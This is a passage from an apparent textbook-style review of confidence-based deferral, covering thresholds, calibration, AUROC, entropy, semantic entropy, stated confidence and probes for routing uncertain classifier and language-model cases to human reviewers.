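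Chow's paper also provides a way to check whether confidences are true probabilities. If they are, they predict the error rate without any labels, so 100 cases with an average confidence of 95% should contain about five errors. The check compares this prediction with a count of actual errors. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) tested Laya, a text classifier that chooses from a list of options, on 1,065 synthetic items labelled by a language model. On questions with 12 options, Laya's average confidence was 95%, which predicts 5% errors, but 28% of its answers were wrong.

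A designer can also skip the formula and search held-out data for the cut-off with the lowest total penalty. The search tries each confidence level that occurs in the data, adding $c_w$ for every wrong answer the model keeps and $c_\ell$ for every case it defers. The confidences don't need to be true probabilities, but they do need to rank right answers above wrong ones fairly well. Khan and Misri set the penalty at 1 for a mistake and 0.1 for a deferral. On new items, the cut-off they found gave an average penalty of 0.103, slightly worse than the 0.100 from deferring everything. Laya's confident wrong answers to the 12-option questions ranked above many right answers to other questions. When Khan and Misri corrected the confidences separately for each type of question, the average penalty fell to 0.090.

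**Setting a budget threshold** requires no labels, only the model's confidences on a sample of typical cases. To defer 20% of cases, the designer sorts 1,000 of them by confidence and puts the cut-off just above the 200th lowest. The budget depends on staffing. If 100 cases arrive each hour and two doctors can each review 12 per hour, the queue will keep growing at any deferral rate above 24%. Singh and colleagues include this limit in their cost model and add that delays also have a cost.

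Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, show why a fixed number of human reviews should go to the cases where the model is least confident. If the model's probabilities are accurate and the reviewer makes no mistakes, reviewing a yes-or-no case removes the model's chance of error. That chance is greatest when the probability is 50%, so the cases closest to 50% should be reviewed first. This holds when the goal is accuracy, but tasks with rare positives often use the F1 score, which rewards finding positives without raising many false alarms. The best cut-off between yes and no is then half the F1 score achieved, so a system that reaches 0.6 should focus its reviews around 30%.

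Some organisations set the threshold by the error rate they can tolerate. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) describes the steps for a translation company that will accept a given number of faulty segments per 100. The company takes a representative sample, finds the cut-off that leaves no more than that number of faulty segments unreviewed, and counts how many segments it would have to review. The method assumes reviewers fix every error they see, so in practice the finished translation will contain more errors than planned.

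A system can also miss its error target because the cut-off that just met it on held-out data may have done so by chance. Khan and Misri aimed for 10% errors among the answers Laya kept. Even with corrected confidences, the error rate on new items averaged 10.5% and exceeded the target in all ten repetitions. A designer who needs to stay under a limit should leave a margin.

Sometimes one cut-off is not enough. With Laya's original confidences, a single cut-off aimed at a 10% error rate kept only 6.9% of items, of which 13.0% were wrong. A separate cut-off for each type of question kept 45.4%, of which 10.3% were wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposed a separate cut-off for each class when errors in the estimated probabilities prevent Chow's rule from giving the best trade-off.

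Whichever method a designer uses, Lonkar recommends choosing the threshold on one set of cases, testing it once on another, and not relaxing the threshold after seeing the test errors. The test set may have to be large. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, the model must get all of 2,995 independent cases right.

### The four premises

The argument for a trigger is that low confidence marks the cases a person should decide. It depends on four premises:

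1. The signal ranks the model's errors: the lower the confidence, the more often the model is wrong.
2. The signal can be read as a probability, so that answers with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time. Only thresholds from the cost formula need this.
3. The person does better where the model is unsure: the person's relative advantage grows as the model's confidence falls.
4. The handover does not change the person's accuracy.

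A confidence trigger works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Otherwise, deferring the least confident 20% of cases removes no more of the model's errors than deferring a random 20%, and moving the threshold doesn't help.

If confidence scores rank cases correctly by risk of error but are not accurate probabilities, the formula puts the cut-off in the wrong place. An overconfident model keeps cases it should defer, and an underconfident one wastes the person's time with cases it could have kept. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of a constant bias. A budget threshold still defers the same cases, because correcting the scores without reordering them does not change which are lowest.

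If the person does not do better where the model is unsure, the trigger finds the model's errors but the handover may not fix them. Suppose the model has a 55% chance of being right on one photograph and a 70% chance on another, and the doctor has a 50% chance on the first and a 95% chance on the second. The trigger defers the 55% photograph first, which makes a mistake slightly more likely, even though the doctor would have helped far more with the other one.

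This premise can hold even if the person is also less accurate on hard cases. If the model's accuracy falls from 90% on easy cases to 60% on hard ones while the doctor's falls from 95% to 80%, the doctor's advantage grows from 5 to 20 percentage points. The requirement is weaker still for a single fixed threshold, where the person's advantage only has to be greater than the relative cost of a handover on cases below the threshold and smaller than that cost on cases above it.

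If the handover changes the person's accuracy, the gain measured in testing may not appear in use. Singh and colleagues warn that a heavy review load can tire experts and raise their error rate over a long shift. If that rate rose from 10% to 20%, the correct threshold in the earlier example would fall from 65% to 55%. Trained deferrers have the same weakness when they learn from answers that people gave under conditions different from those in use.

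### The practical case for a trigger

Under some conditions, a trained deferrer cannot improve on a trigger. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that if ranking cases by the model's true chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second party, then deferring the cases with the lowest chance first produces the best possible deferral curve. The two rankings always match when the second party is equally accurate on every case. When they match, a trained rule could at best equal the trigger, and any noise in its estimate of the second party's strengths would make it worse.

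The trigger is also much easier to set up. It needs neither retraining nor the doctor's past answers, so a clinic can use it as soon as the model arrives, even if the clinic cannot modify the model. The rule for choosing cases still works when a new doctor joins, whereas a deferrer trained on the previous doctor's answers may not suit the new one. If a doctor is away for a day, staff can halve the deferral rate by changing the threshold. They can also switch to any other model that reports a confidence score, as long as they reset the threshold, because the effect of a cut-off depends on how the confidences are calibrated. For example, a cut-off of 0.9 kept 34.0% of Laya's answers before Khan and Misri corrected its confidences and 29.0% afterwards, and the error rate among the kept answers fell from 16.0% to 5.8%.

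The clinic still needs some of the doctor's answers to know whether deferral is worthwhile. Estimating a single error rate takes far fewer answers than learning how that rate varies from case to case. About 400 graded photographs are enough to measure an error rate near 10% to within 3 percentage points. They should be photographs on which the model has low confidence, since those are the ones the doctor will receive.

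## Signals of uncertainty in classifiers and language models

A trigger needs a number that changes when the model is likely to be wrong. The earlier examples used a classifier's top probability, but there are several other signals, and they don't always flag the same cases. Uncertainty is harder to measure in language models because they answer in free text, with no fixed list of options to assign probabilities to. Their providers may also hide the underlying probabilities.

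### Measuring how well a signal ranks errors

Researchers usually measure ranking with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Suppose a model gives three right answers with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones with confidences of 0.7 and 0.5. Of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has higher confidence in all but one (0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A signal unrelated to correctness scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

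The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every confidence leaves it unchanged. It measures how well a signal separates errors from correct answers, but not whether the signal can be read as a probability. It also doesn't account for how well the person would do on the same cases.

AUROC measures how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its errors. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a pilot with 135 trials, confidence had an AUROC of 0.919 for gpt-5 and 0.644 for gpt-5-nano. It could not be computed for the newer gpt-5.5, which made no errors. For any very accurate model, AUROC may depend on a handful of mistakes.

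### Top probability, margin and entropy

The retinal photograph from the first section had probabilities of 0.46, 0.17, 0.28, 0.06 and 0.02 for the five grades. Three signals come directly from such a list:

$$\text{confidence} = p_{(1)} \qquad \text{margin} = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)} \qquad H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the largest and second-largest probabilities, and $H$ is the entropy, in nats because it uses natural logarithms. The photograph has a confidence of 0.46, a margin of 0.18 and an entropy of 1.28. Entropy ranges from 0, when one answer has all the probability, to $\ln K$, when all answers are equally likely. For five grades the maximum is 1.61. Once the model has run, computing all three signals takes only a little arithmetic.

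On a yes-or-no question, the three always rank cases in the same order. With more answers to choose from, they can conflict:

| Probabilities | Confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.23 |

Confidence and margin would defer the two-way tie first, while entropy would first defer the case with one favourite and four outsiders. If the probabilities are accurate and all mistakes are equally bad, the tie should go first, because its answer has a 50% chance of being wrong, against 40% for the other case. Entropy reverses this order because it measures how widely the probability is spread, whereas confidence measures how likely the chosen answer is to be right.

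Margin is the gap between the two highest class probabilities, so it is small when the top two classes are close. A case with probabilities of 0.45, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10 has lower confidence than a tie between two classes at 0.50 each, but a much wider margin (0.30 versus 0). Ranking by confidence would therefore defer this case before the tie, while ranking by margin would defer the tie first.

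The wider spread can still be more worrying when some mistakes matter more than others. If the tie is between grades 1 and 2, the patient doesn't need a specialist either way. If the most likely grade in the wider spread is 1, there is a 30% chance that the true grade is 3 or above. But a tie between grades 1 and 5 would have the same low entropy as a tie between grades 1 and 2. A clinic that cares about referrals should use the yes-or-no version of the question from the first section.

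### Disagreement within an ensemble

A model can be unsure because it has seen too few similar cases (epistemic uncertainty) or because the case itself leaves the answer open (aleatoric uncertainty). A rare eye condition missing from the training set causes the first kind, and a badly blurred photograph causes the second. Lin and colleagues describe this usual division, in which more training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but generally not aleatoric uncertainty. A single network's probabilities reflect both kinds without separating them.

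An ensemble is a way to estimate them separately. The designer trains several networks for the same task, for example from different random starting weights, and compares their outputs. Where the training data settle the answer, the networks should agree. Where the data leave it open, they may each have learned something different. With $M$ networks, a common measure of disagreement is

$$D = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

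where $p_m$ is the list of probabilities from network $m$ and $\bar p$ is the average of those lists.

Suppose four networks estimate the probability that a patient needs a specialist. On a blurred photograph, all four give 0.5. On a photograph of a rare condition, two give 0.99 and two give 0.01. The average probability is 0.5 in both cases, and its entropy is 0.693. Subtracting the average of the networks' individual entropies from 0.693 gives their disagreement. That average is 0.693 for the blurred photograph, so the disagreement is zero. For the rare condition it is 0.056, so the disagreement is 0.637.

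Whether deferral will help depends partly on why the model is unsure. A doctor looking at a blurred photograph lacks the same information as the model, but may well recognise a condition that the model never saw in training. A confidence trigger would treat the two cases alike.

Separating the two takes roughly $M$ times as much compute, both to train and to run. Agreement within the ensemble is also weaker evidence than it seems. The image study by Steyvers and colleagues found that different networks tend to make similar mistakes, so all of them can agree on a wrong answer.

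### The size of a conformal prediction set

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of plausible answers. A larger set usually indicates more doubt. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, use it as a trigger. The common "split" version, with the simplest scoring rule, works as follows:

1. Set aside $n$ cases with known answers that played no part in training.
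2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer, so a high score means the truth looked unlikely.
3. Choose a tolerable miss rate $\alpha$. Sort the scores and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ from the bottom, rounded up, as the cut-off $q$.
4. For a new case, put every answer with a probability of at least $1-q$ into the set.
5. Let the model decide if the set has exactly one answer, and defer otherwise.

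With 99 cases and a miss rate of 10%, $q$ is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.75, an answer needs a probability of at least 0.25 to enter the set. The set for the retinal photograph then contains two grades, grade 1 at 0.46 and grade 3 at 0.28, so the photograph goes to a doctor.

The method guarantees that the set contains the true answer with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, however poor the model's probabilities are. A poor model produces larger sets. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from the same group of patients satisfy this assumption, but a new camera or a different group of patients can violate it.

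The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so it doesn't apply to the kept cases alone. Suppose 80% of sets have one answer, which no doctor will check, and 20% have two answers and always contain the truth. The overall rate still reaches 90% when only 87.5% of the single answers are right.

With this scoring rule, the trigger is sometimes equivalent to an ordinary confidence threshold. If an answer needs a probability above 0.5 to enter the set, no set can contain two answers, so the system defers exactly when the top probability is too low and the set is empty. If the required probability is lower, a second answer that is likely enough to enter the set can also trigger deferral, much as a narrow margin between the top two answers would.

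Under the simple rule, Bary and colleagues defer cases with empty sets, because these cases are usually highly ambiguous. Raising the tolerated miss rate can therefore reduce deferrals at first, as sets shrink to one answer, and then increase them as more sets become empty. Two alternative rules score an answer by adding up probabilities from the most likely answer downwards. Under those rules, an empty set usually means the model is extremely confident, so the model keeps the case.

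### Language models that choose from a list

Some language models now return probabilities for a fixed list of options, so every classifier signal applies to them. OpenAI made one such service generally available in October 2026 (*Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). Among other types of answer, it can return the probability that a condition is true. In *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an executive at Box, a document storage company, describes using the service to classify business documents and send lower-confidence cases to reviewers.

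In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested 13 of these "decision models" on 1,273 medical exam questions with four options each. The probability each model gave its chosen option helped distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC ranging from 0.766 for Clef Flash to 0.901 for Decider V1.1 27B.

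JEV, from the company TypeSafe, made 149 errors on 1,273 questions. Only 15 of them were among the 877 answers with a probability of at least 0.90. A threshold of 0.90 would therefore send the other 396 questions to a person, and these contain 134 of the errors. A random selection of 396 questions would contain about 46 errors.

But the models that wrote their answers as text were usually more accurate, so a convenient uncertainty signal makes up for a weaker model only if the person answering the deferred questions is very accurate. GPT-6.1 Sol, at a low reasoning setting, made 40 errors without deferring any questions. For JEV and a person to match that, the person could get at most 25 of the 396 deferred questions wrong, even though the deferred questions would be the ones that were hardest for JEV.

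The probabilities also varied between runs for some models, though four models returned identical probabilities every time. JEV gave its chosen answer the same probability in all three runs on only 45% of questions, although the average change was small, at 0.014. Freyer and colleagues note that a case near the threshold could go to a reviewer on one run and not on the next.

### Token probabilities in a written answer

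A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of the $L$ tokens it wrote:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ means all the tokens before position $i$. This sequence probability falls with length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a twenty-token answer only 0.12. A trigger set on it would defer long answers just for being long.

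The usual correction is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. Perplexity is the exponential of minus that average, and here it is 1.11 for both answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) also normalise for length this way but note that the correction has little theoretical justification. It assumes that a long answer is no more uncertain than a short one, which will be false for many questions.

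Mean token entropy also averages over positions but uses the whole distribution at each one:

$$\text{MTE} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} H_i$$

where $H_i$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token at position $i$. All of these signals need only the one answer that the model has already written.

The choice among mean token entropy, sequence probability and perplexity may matter less than which text they are computed on. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) tested all three on 2,411 individual actions by Qwen3-80B in a simulated household, with GPT-5.2 judging which actions were mistakes. Mean token entropy had an AUROC of 0.710 on the short text that named the action, but 0.596 on the reasoning written beforehand. The corresponding figures were 0.704 and 0.682 for sequence probability, and 0.684 and 0.616 for perplexity.

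Token-level signals are better at telling hard questions from easy ones than at telling good answers from bad ones to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested four such signals on questions from mathematics competitions and a graduate-level science test. They distinguished between questions better than between answers in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and signal, although the difference was statistically clear in only 34. This suits deferral, which has to choose between cases, but would be a drawback for a system that generates several answers to one question and keeps the most certain.

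### Semantic entropy

Token signals also combine uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about its phrasing. A model asked for the capital of France might be equally likely to answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital is Paris". The entropy at the first token is then $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats, even though all three responses give the same answer.

Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by computing entropy over meanings. Their method samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model makes that judgment. The entropy is

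$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

where $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability of meaning $c$. The full version adds up the sequence probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals so they sum to one. The discrete version uses each group's share of the samples.

One of their examples of an unstable answer is the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The correct answer is KRAS G12C, a mutated protein, but a model sometimes said G12D instead. Suppose ten samples come out as follows:

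| Meaning | Examples of wording | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | "KRAS G12C"; "It targets the G12C mutant of KRAS" | 6 | 0.6 |
| KRAS G12D | "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D"; "The G12D mutation" | 3 | 0.3 |
| EGFR | "It inhibits EGFR" | 1 | 0.1 |

The discrete semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.90 nats. If all ten answers are worded differently, counting each wording as a separate answer gives $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. If all ten were different wordings of "KRAS G12C", the entropy over wordings would still be 2.30 nats, but the semantic entropy would be zero. A simpler signal from the same samples is the share of the largest group, 0.6 in the first case, which corresponds to a classifier's top probability.

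Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and school arithmetic, with six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Semantic entropy with ten samples averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning. The discrete version did about as well. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) compares the two versions in more detail for Falcon-7B and reports that they differed by at most 0.013 on any of five datasets.

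*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that semantic entropy with ten samples takes 11 times as much computation as asking the model to state its confidence. In its tests of 12 models that handle both images and text, signals based on the meaning of several samples ranked errors best on long open-ended answers, while stated confidence was close to chance. The extra computation may be easy to justify where a doctor's review costs far more than ten model calls, but harder to justify in a system that must answer at once.

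Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. When Llama 2 was asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, it sometimes gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and sometimes only the year. The method treated these answers as having different meanings and marked a correct answer as doubtful.

More seriously, semantic entropy misses errors the model makes every time. If all ten samples contain the same misconception, the entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues target only errors that vary between samples, and in 2024 they found enough of these for the signal to work well.

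Later training methods may have weakened the uncertainty signal from agreement between sampled answers. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers had the same meaning. Signals based on agreement have an AUROC of 0.5 on those questions because every answer gets the same score, while token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603. Liu traces the loss of variety to the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. For Qwen3-14B, the share of questions whose sampled answers all had the same meaning rose from 1.0% before that training to 28.5% after it.

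No single method is best in other comparisons either. In *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), a study of models that take audio input, semantic entropy was among the best signals on tests of understanding and reasoning, but the methods' ranking was less stable on tests of trustworthiness. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.699 for semantic entropy on one dataset and 0.459 on another.

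### Asking the model about its own answer

An approach that needs less computation is to show the model its answer and ask whether it is right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version called P(True). The model first writes an answer. It then receives a second prompt containing the question, the proposed answer, and a choice between (A) the answer is true and (B) the answer is false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to option A.

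Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% for typical answers. Adding examples mostly improved its calibration and did less for its ranking of answers. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking whether one of them was correct helped considerably on short answers and less on long ones, such as computer programs. Kadavath and colleagues also found that models of every size could judge a smaller model's answers more easily than a larger one's. A model may have trouble spotting its own errors because they already look plausible to it.

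P(True) averaged an AUROC of 0.698 in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues, well below semantic entropy's, although it improved with model size. Their version had up to 20 worked examples in the prompt, so it needed some labelled data.

**Stated confidence** is simpler still to obtain, by prompting the model for an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, collected these ratings from 33 models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. The AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, no better than chance, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer or larger models did not always score higher. OpenAI's two open-weight models scored about 0.80, while its GPT-5.4 scored 0.649.

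A model's AUROC can differ widely between subjects, even when its overall score is reasonable. Averaged over all models, stated confidence ranked errors best on applied and professional questions (AUROC 0.750) and worst on formal reasoning (0.655). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485 on natural science, so a trigger on its stated confidence would do no better than random deferral on the science questions. Most differences between subjects within a single model were too noisy to rely on, but Gemini's gap was larger than sampling error could explain.

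The AUROC can also improve without the model getting better at flagging its mistakes. It rose from 0.565 to 0.771 between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, mainly because the newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had confidently got wrong. On the few questions that only the newer model got wrong, its average confidence was still 91. Claude Opus 4.5 improved on Opus 4.1 differently, with average confidence falling from 89 to 81 on the confident errors that remained. That change is more useful for deferral because it makes the remaining errors more likely to be sent to a person.

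The wording of the request also matters. For 20 of the models, Cacioli had results from another test, in which the model was asked after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. Performance on that test did not correlate with how well the model's 0-to-100 confidence worked on MMLU. A designer therefore needs to test the exact prompt that the system will use.

Models often give the same few confidence values, which limits where a threshold can be set. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of automated grading, Claude Haiku used 13 different confidence values and had an AUROC of 0.857, while Gemini Lite used only three and had an AUROC of 0.678. With three values, a school that wanted to defer 10% of its scripts might have to choose between deferring almost none and almost all of them.

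Software that extracts stated confidence from a model's answers can also distort the results. In the first version of Cacioli's study, the program recorded a confidence of 50 whenever it couldn't find one in the text. This happened on 980 of 1,500 answers from one of OpenAI's open-weight models. The model's AUROC was 0.530 with those entries and 0.800 without them.

### Probes on internal activations

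A probe is a small classifier that works on a language model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while they process text. The simplest kind takes the list of activations $h$ at one position and computes

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

with weights $w$ and an offset $b$ fitted to examples of the model's right and wrong answers. A threshold on $\hat p$ is still a trigger, because the examples contain nothing about the person. Once trained, a probe adds almost no cost, since the model computes the activations anyway.

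Kadavath and colleagues trained a related predictor, called P(IK) for "I know", and adjusted the whole model during that training. It estimates from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly, so a system could defer without generating an answer. For training, they sampled 30 answers to each question and counted how many were right. After training on trivia, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.687 on programming tasks and 0.606 on predicting the last word of a passage. When they also trained it on those tasks, its AUROC rose to 0.881 on programming and 0.853 on last-word prediction.

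Probes on newer models have the same weakness. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) trained probes on Qwen-3-8B's answers about biographies and also tested them outside that setting, on subjects such as books, cities and films:

| Signal | AUROC on familiar biography questions | Average AUROC outside the training setting |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.724 | 0.608 |
| Small neural network as probe | 0.737 | 0.572 |
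| Entropy | 0.669 | 0.682 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.719 | 0.668 |

The probes did slightly better than entropy on familiar questions but clearly worse on others. The more flexible probe had the best result on biographies and the worst outside them. A probe could suit a clinic that regularly sees similar cases, while entropy might be better for a general-purpose assistant.

A probe's high AUROC doesn't show that the activations contain information missing from the output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on cybersecurity questions. It first combined many signals from outside the model, including the answer's wording, token probabilities and agreement between samples, and then added the activations. When the models had to recall catalogue codes, the activations raised the AUROC by 0.004 or less. On multiple-choice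 questions, the gains were 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. The code task left little room for improvement, because for Qwen the code alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.983.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) similarly found that, for freely written answers, a baseline using ten features of the visible text matched or beat the probes. Designers considering a probe should first try a simple classifier on the text.

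### When the provider hides token probabilities

Many organisations use a language model through a provider's interface and see only what the provider returns. The table shows what each signal requires and roughly how much computation it adds beyond generating the answer.

| Signal | Access required | Extra cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, perplexity | Probabilities of the tokens in the answer | None |
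| Mean token entropy | Probabilities of the alternatives at each position | None |
| P(True) | Probability of one token in a follow-up answer | One short query |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens |
| Agreement between samples, discrete semantic entropy | Text only | Five to ten more answers, plus grouping |
| Full semantic entropy | Text and token probabilities | Five to ten more answers, plus grouping |
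| Probe | Internal activations | Almost none after training |

If the provider returns only text, a designer can still use stated confidence and agreement between samples. The designer can also approximate P(True) by asking the true-or-false question many times and counting the answers. Some interfaces give probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, which is enough to approximate entropy. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* used the top 20. A probe requires access to the model's internals, so in practice it can be used only with open-weight models or by the providers themselves.

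Farquhar and colleagues ran into these limits with GPT-4, which did not provide token probabilities at the time. They could not compute full semantic entropy or train a probe, so they used the discrete version on 150 factual claims from biographies that GPT-4 had written. A program turned each claim into questions, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Discrete semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both an adapted P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. When the system rejected fewer than 20% of claims, the remaining claims were also most accurate with semantic entropy, but P(True) did slightly better at higher rejection rates. The AUROC averages over every threshold, so a designer who knows the deferral rate should compare signals at that rate.

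## When the signal misleads: ranking and calibration

The AUROC tests the first premise, that the signal ranks the model's errors. The second premise, that the signal can be read as a probability, needs a separate measurement because a model can rank its answers correctly even when its confidence scores are far too high.

### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, at every confidence level $p$,

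$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

A test set rarely contains many answers with exactly the same confidence, so researchers group answers with similar confidences into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

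Here $n$ is the number of answers, $M$ is the number of bins and $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. Suppose 60 of 100 answers have an average confidence of 0.95 and 85% of them are right, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.65 and 60% are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, which is 0.08.

A low ECE can hide calibration errors that cancel out. If half the answers in the 80% bin come from a group with 95% accuracy and half from a group with 65% accuracy, the bin shows no gap.

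### Good ranking with bad calibration, and the reverse

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and two signals score its confidence in each answer. Signal A gives every right answer 0.95 and every wrong answer 0.85. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its ECE is 0.21, mostly because it is so confident in the wrong answers. Signal B gives every answer 0.80, so its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5.

If a clinic can review 20 cases, it can use signal A to select exactly the 20 errors. With signal B, it has to pick cases at random and finds about four errors. If the clinic instead uses a 75% cost threshold, it defers no cases with either signal. That is the best anyone could do with the little information in signal B, but it wastes signal A's perfect ranking.

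Real signals can differ in the same way. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They then compared several confidence signals for the trained model's answers on HotpotQA and six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

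| Signal | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Separate model trained to predict correctness | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

On HotpotQA, token probability ranked the answers best, but its values were far from the true chances of being right. The probe was much better calibrated, but its ranking was barely better than chance. A designer with a fixed review budget should prefer token probability. A designer with a cost threshold and some labelled cases probably should too, because correcting a signal's values is easier than improving its ranking.

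Even a good AUROC doesn't guarantee that raising the threshold always helps. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, gives the exact condition. The accuracy of the kept cases never falls as the threshold rises if and only if, for every pair of levels $a < b$,

$$P(\text{right} \mid a \le \text{confidence} < b) \;\le\; P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} \ge b)$$

No confidence band should be more accurate than the cases above it. If answers with 70% to 80% confidence are right 85% of the time and answers above 80% are right 82% of the time, raising the threshold from 70% to 80% sends the more accurate group to humans and keeps the less accurate one. A designer can check for such bands on held-out cases before using the trigger.

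### What biased confidence costs

Suppose an update replaces every confidence with its square root, so that 0.64 becomes 0.80. A budget threshold of 20% still defers the same cases because their order hasn't changed, but a cost threshold of 75% now keeps every case whose old confidence was above 56%.

The simplest bias adds the same amount, $\mu$, to every confidence. The model then defers when $p + \mu < \tau^*$, where $p$ is the true chance of being right and $\tau^*$ is the correct threshold. As DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out, this has the same effect as using calibrated confidences with a threshold of $\tau^* - \mu$.

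In the earlier example, a mistake has a loss of 4 and deferring has a loss of 1, so the threshold is 75%. If the model's confidence is 15 points too high, the effective threshold is 60%, and the model acts on every case where its true chance of being right is between 60% and 75%. At 65%, acting has an expected loss of 0.35 × 4 = 1.4, compared with 1 for deferring. If confidence is 15 points too low, the effective threshold is 90%. The model then defers when it has an 85% chance of being right, for a loss of 1, although acting would have an expected loss of only 0.6.

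The proof that a larger bias always causes a larger loss relies on the fact that the wrong choice adds more loss the further a case is from 75%, where acting and deferring have the same expected loss. Suppose the model's true chance of being right is spread evenly between 50% and 100% across 1,000 cases. A bias of 5 points makes the model act on 100 cases it should defer, at an average extra loss of 0.1 each, or 10 in total. A bias of 15 points affects 300 cases at an average extra loss of 0.3, or 90 in total, so a bias three times as large causes nine times the loss.

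A model's bias in estimating its own accuracy is rarely constant across different kinds of cases. In experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, GPT-5-mini's apparent estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the actual 78%, but it was up to 38 percentage points too low on some kinds of cases and up to 27 points too high on others.

### Overconfidence in deep networks

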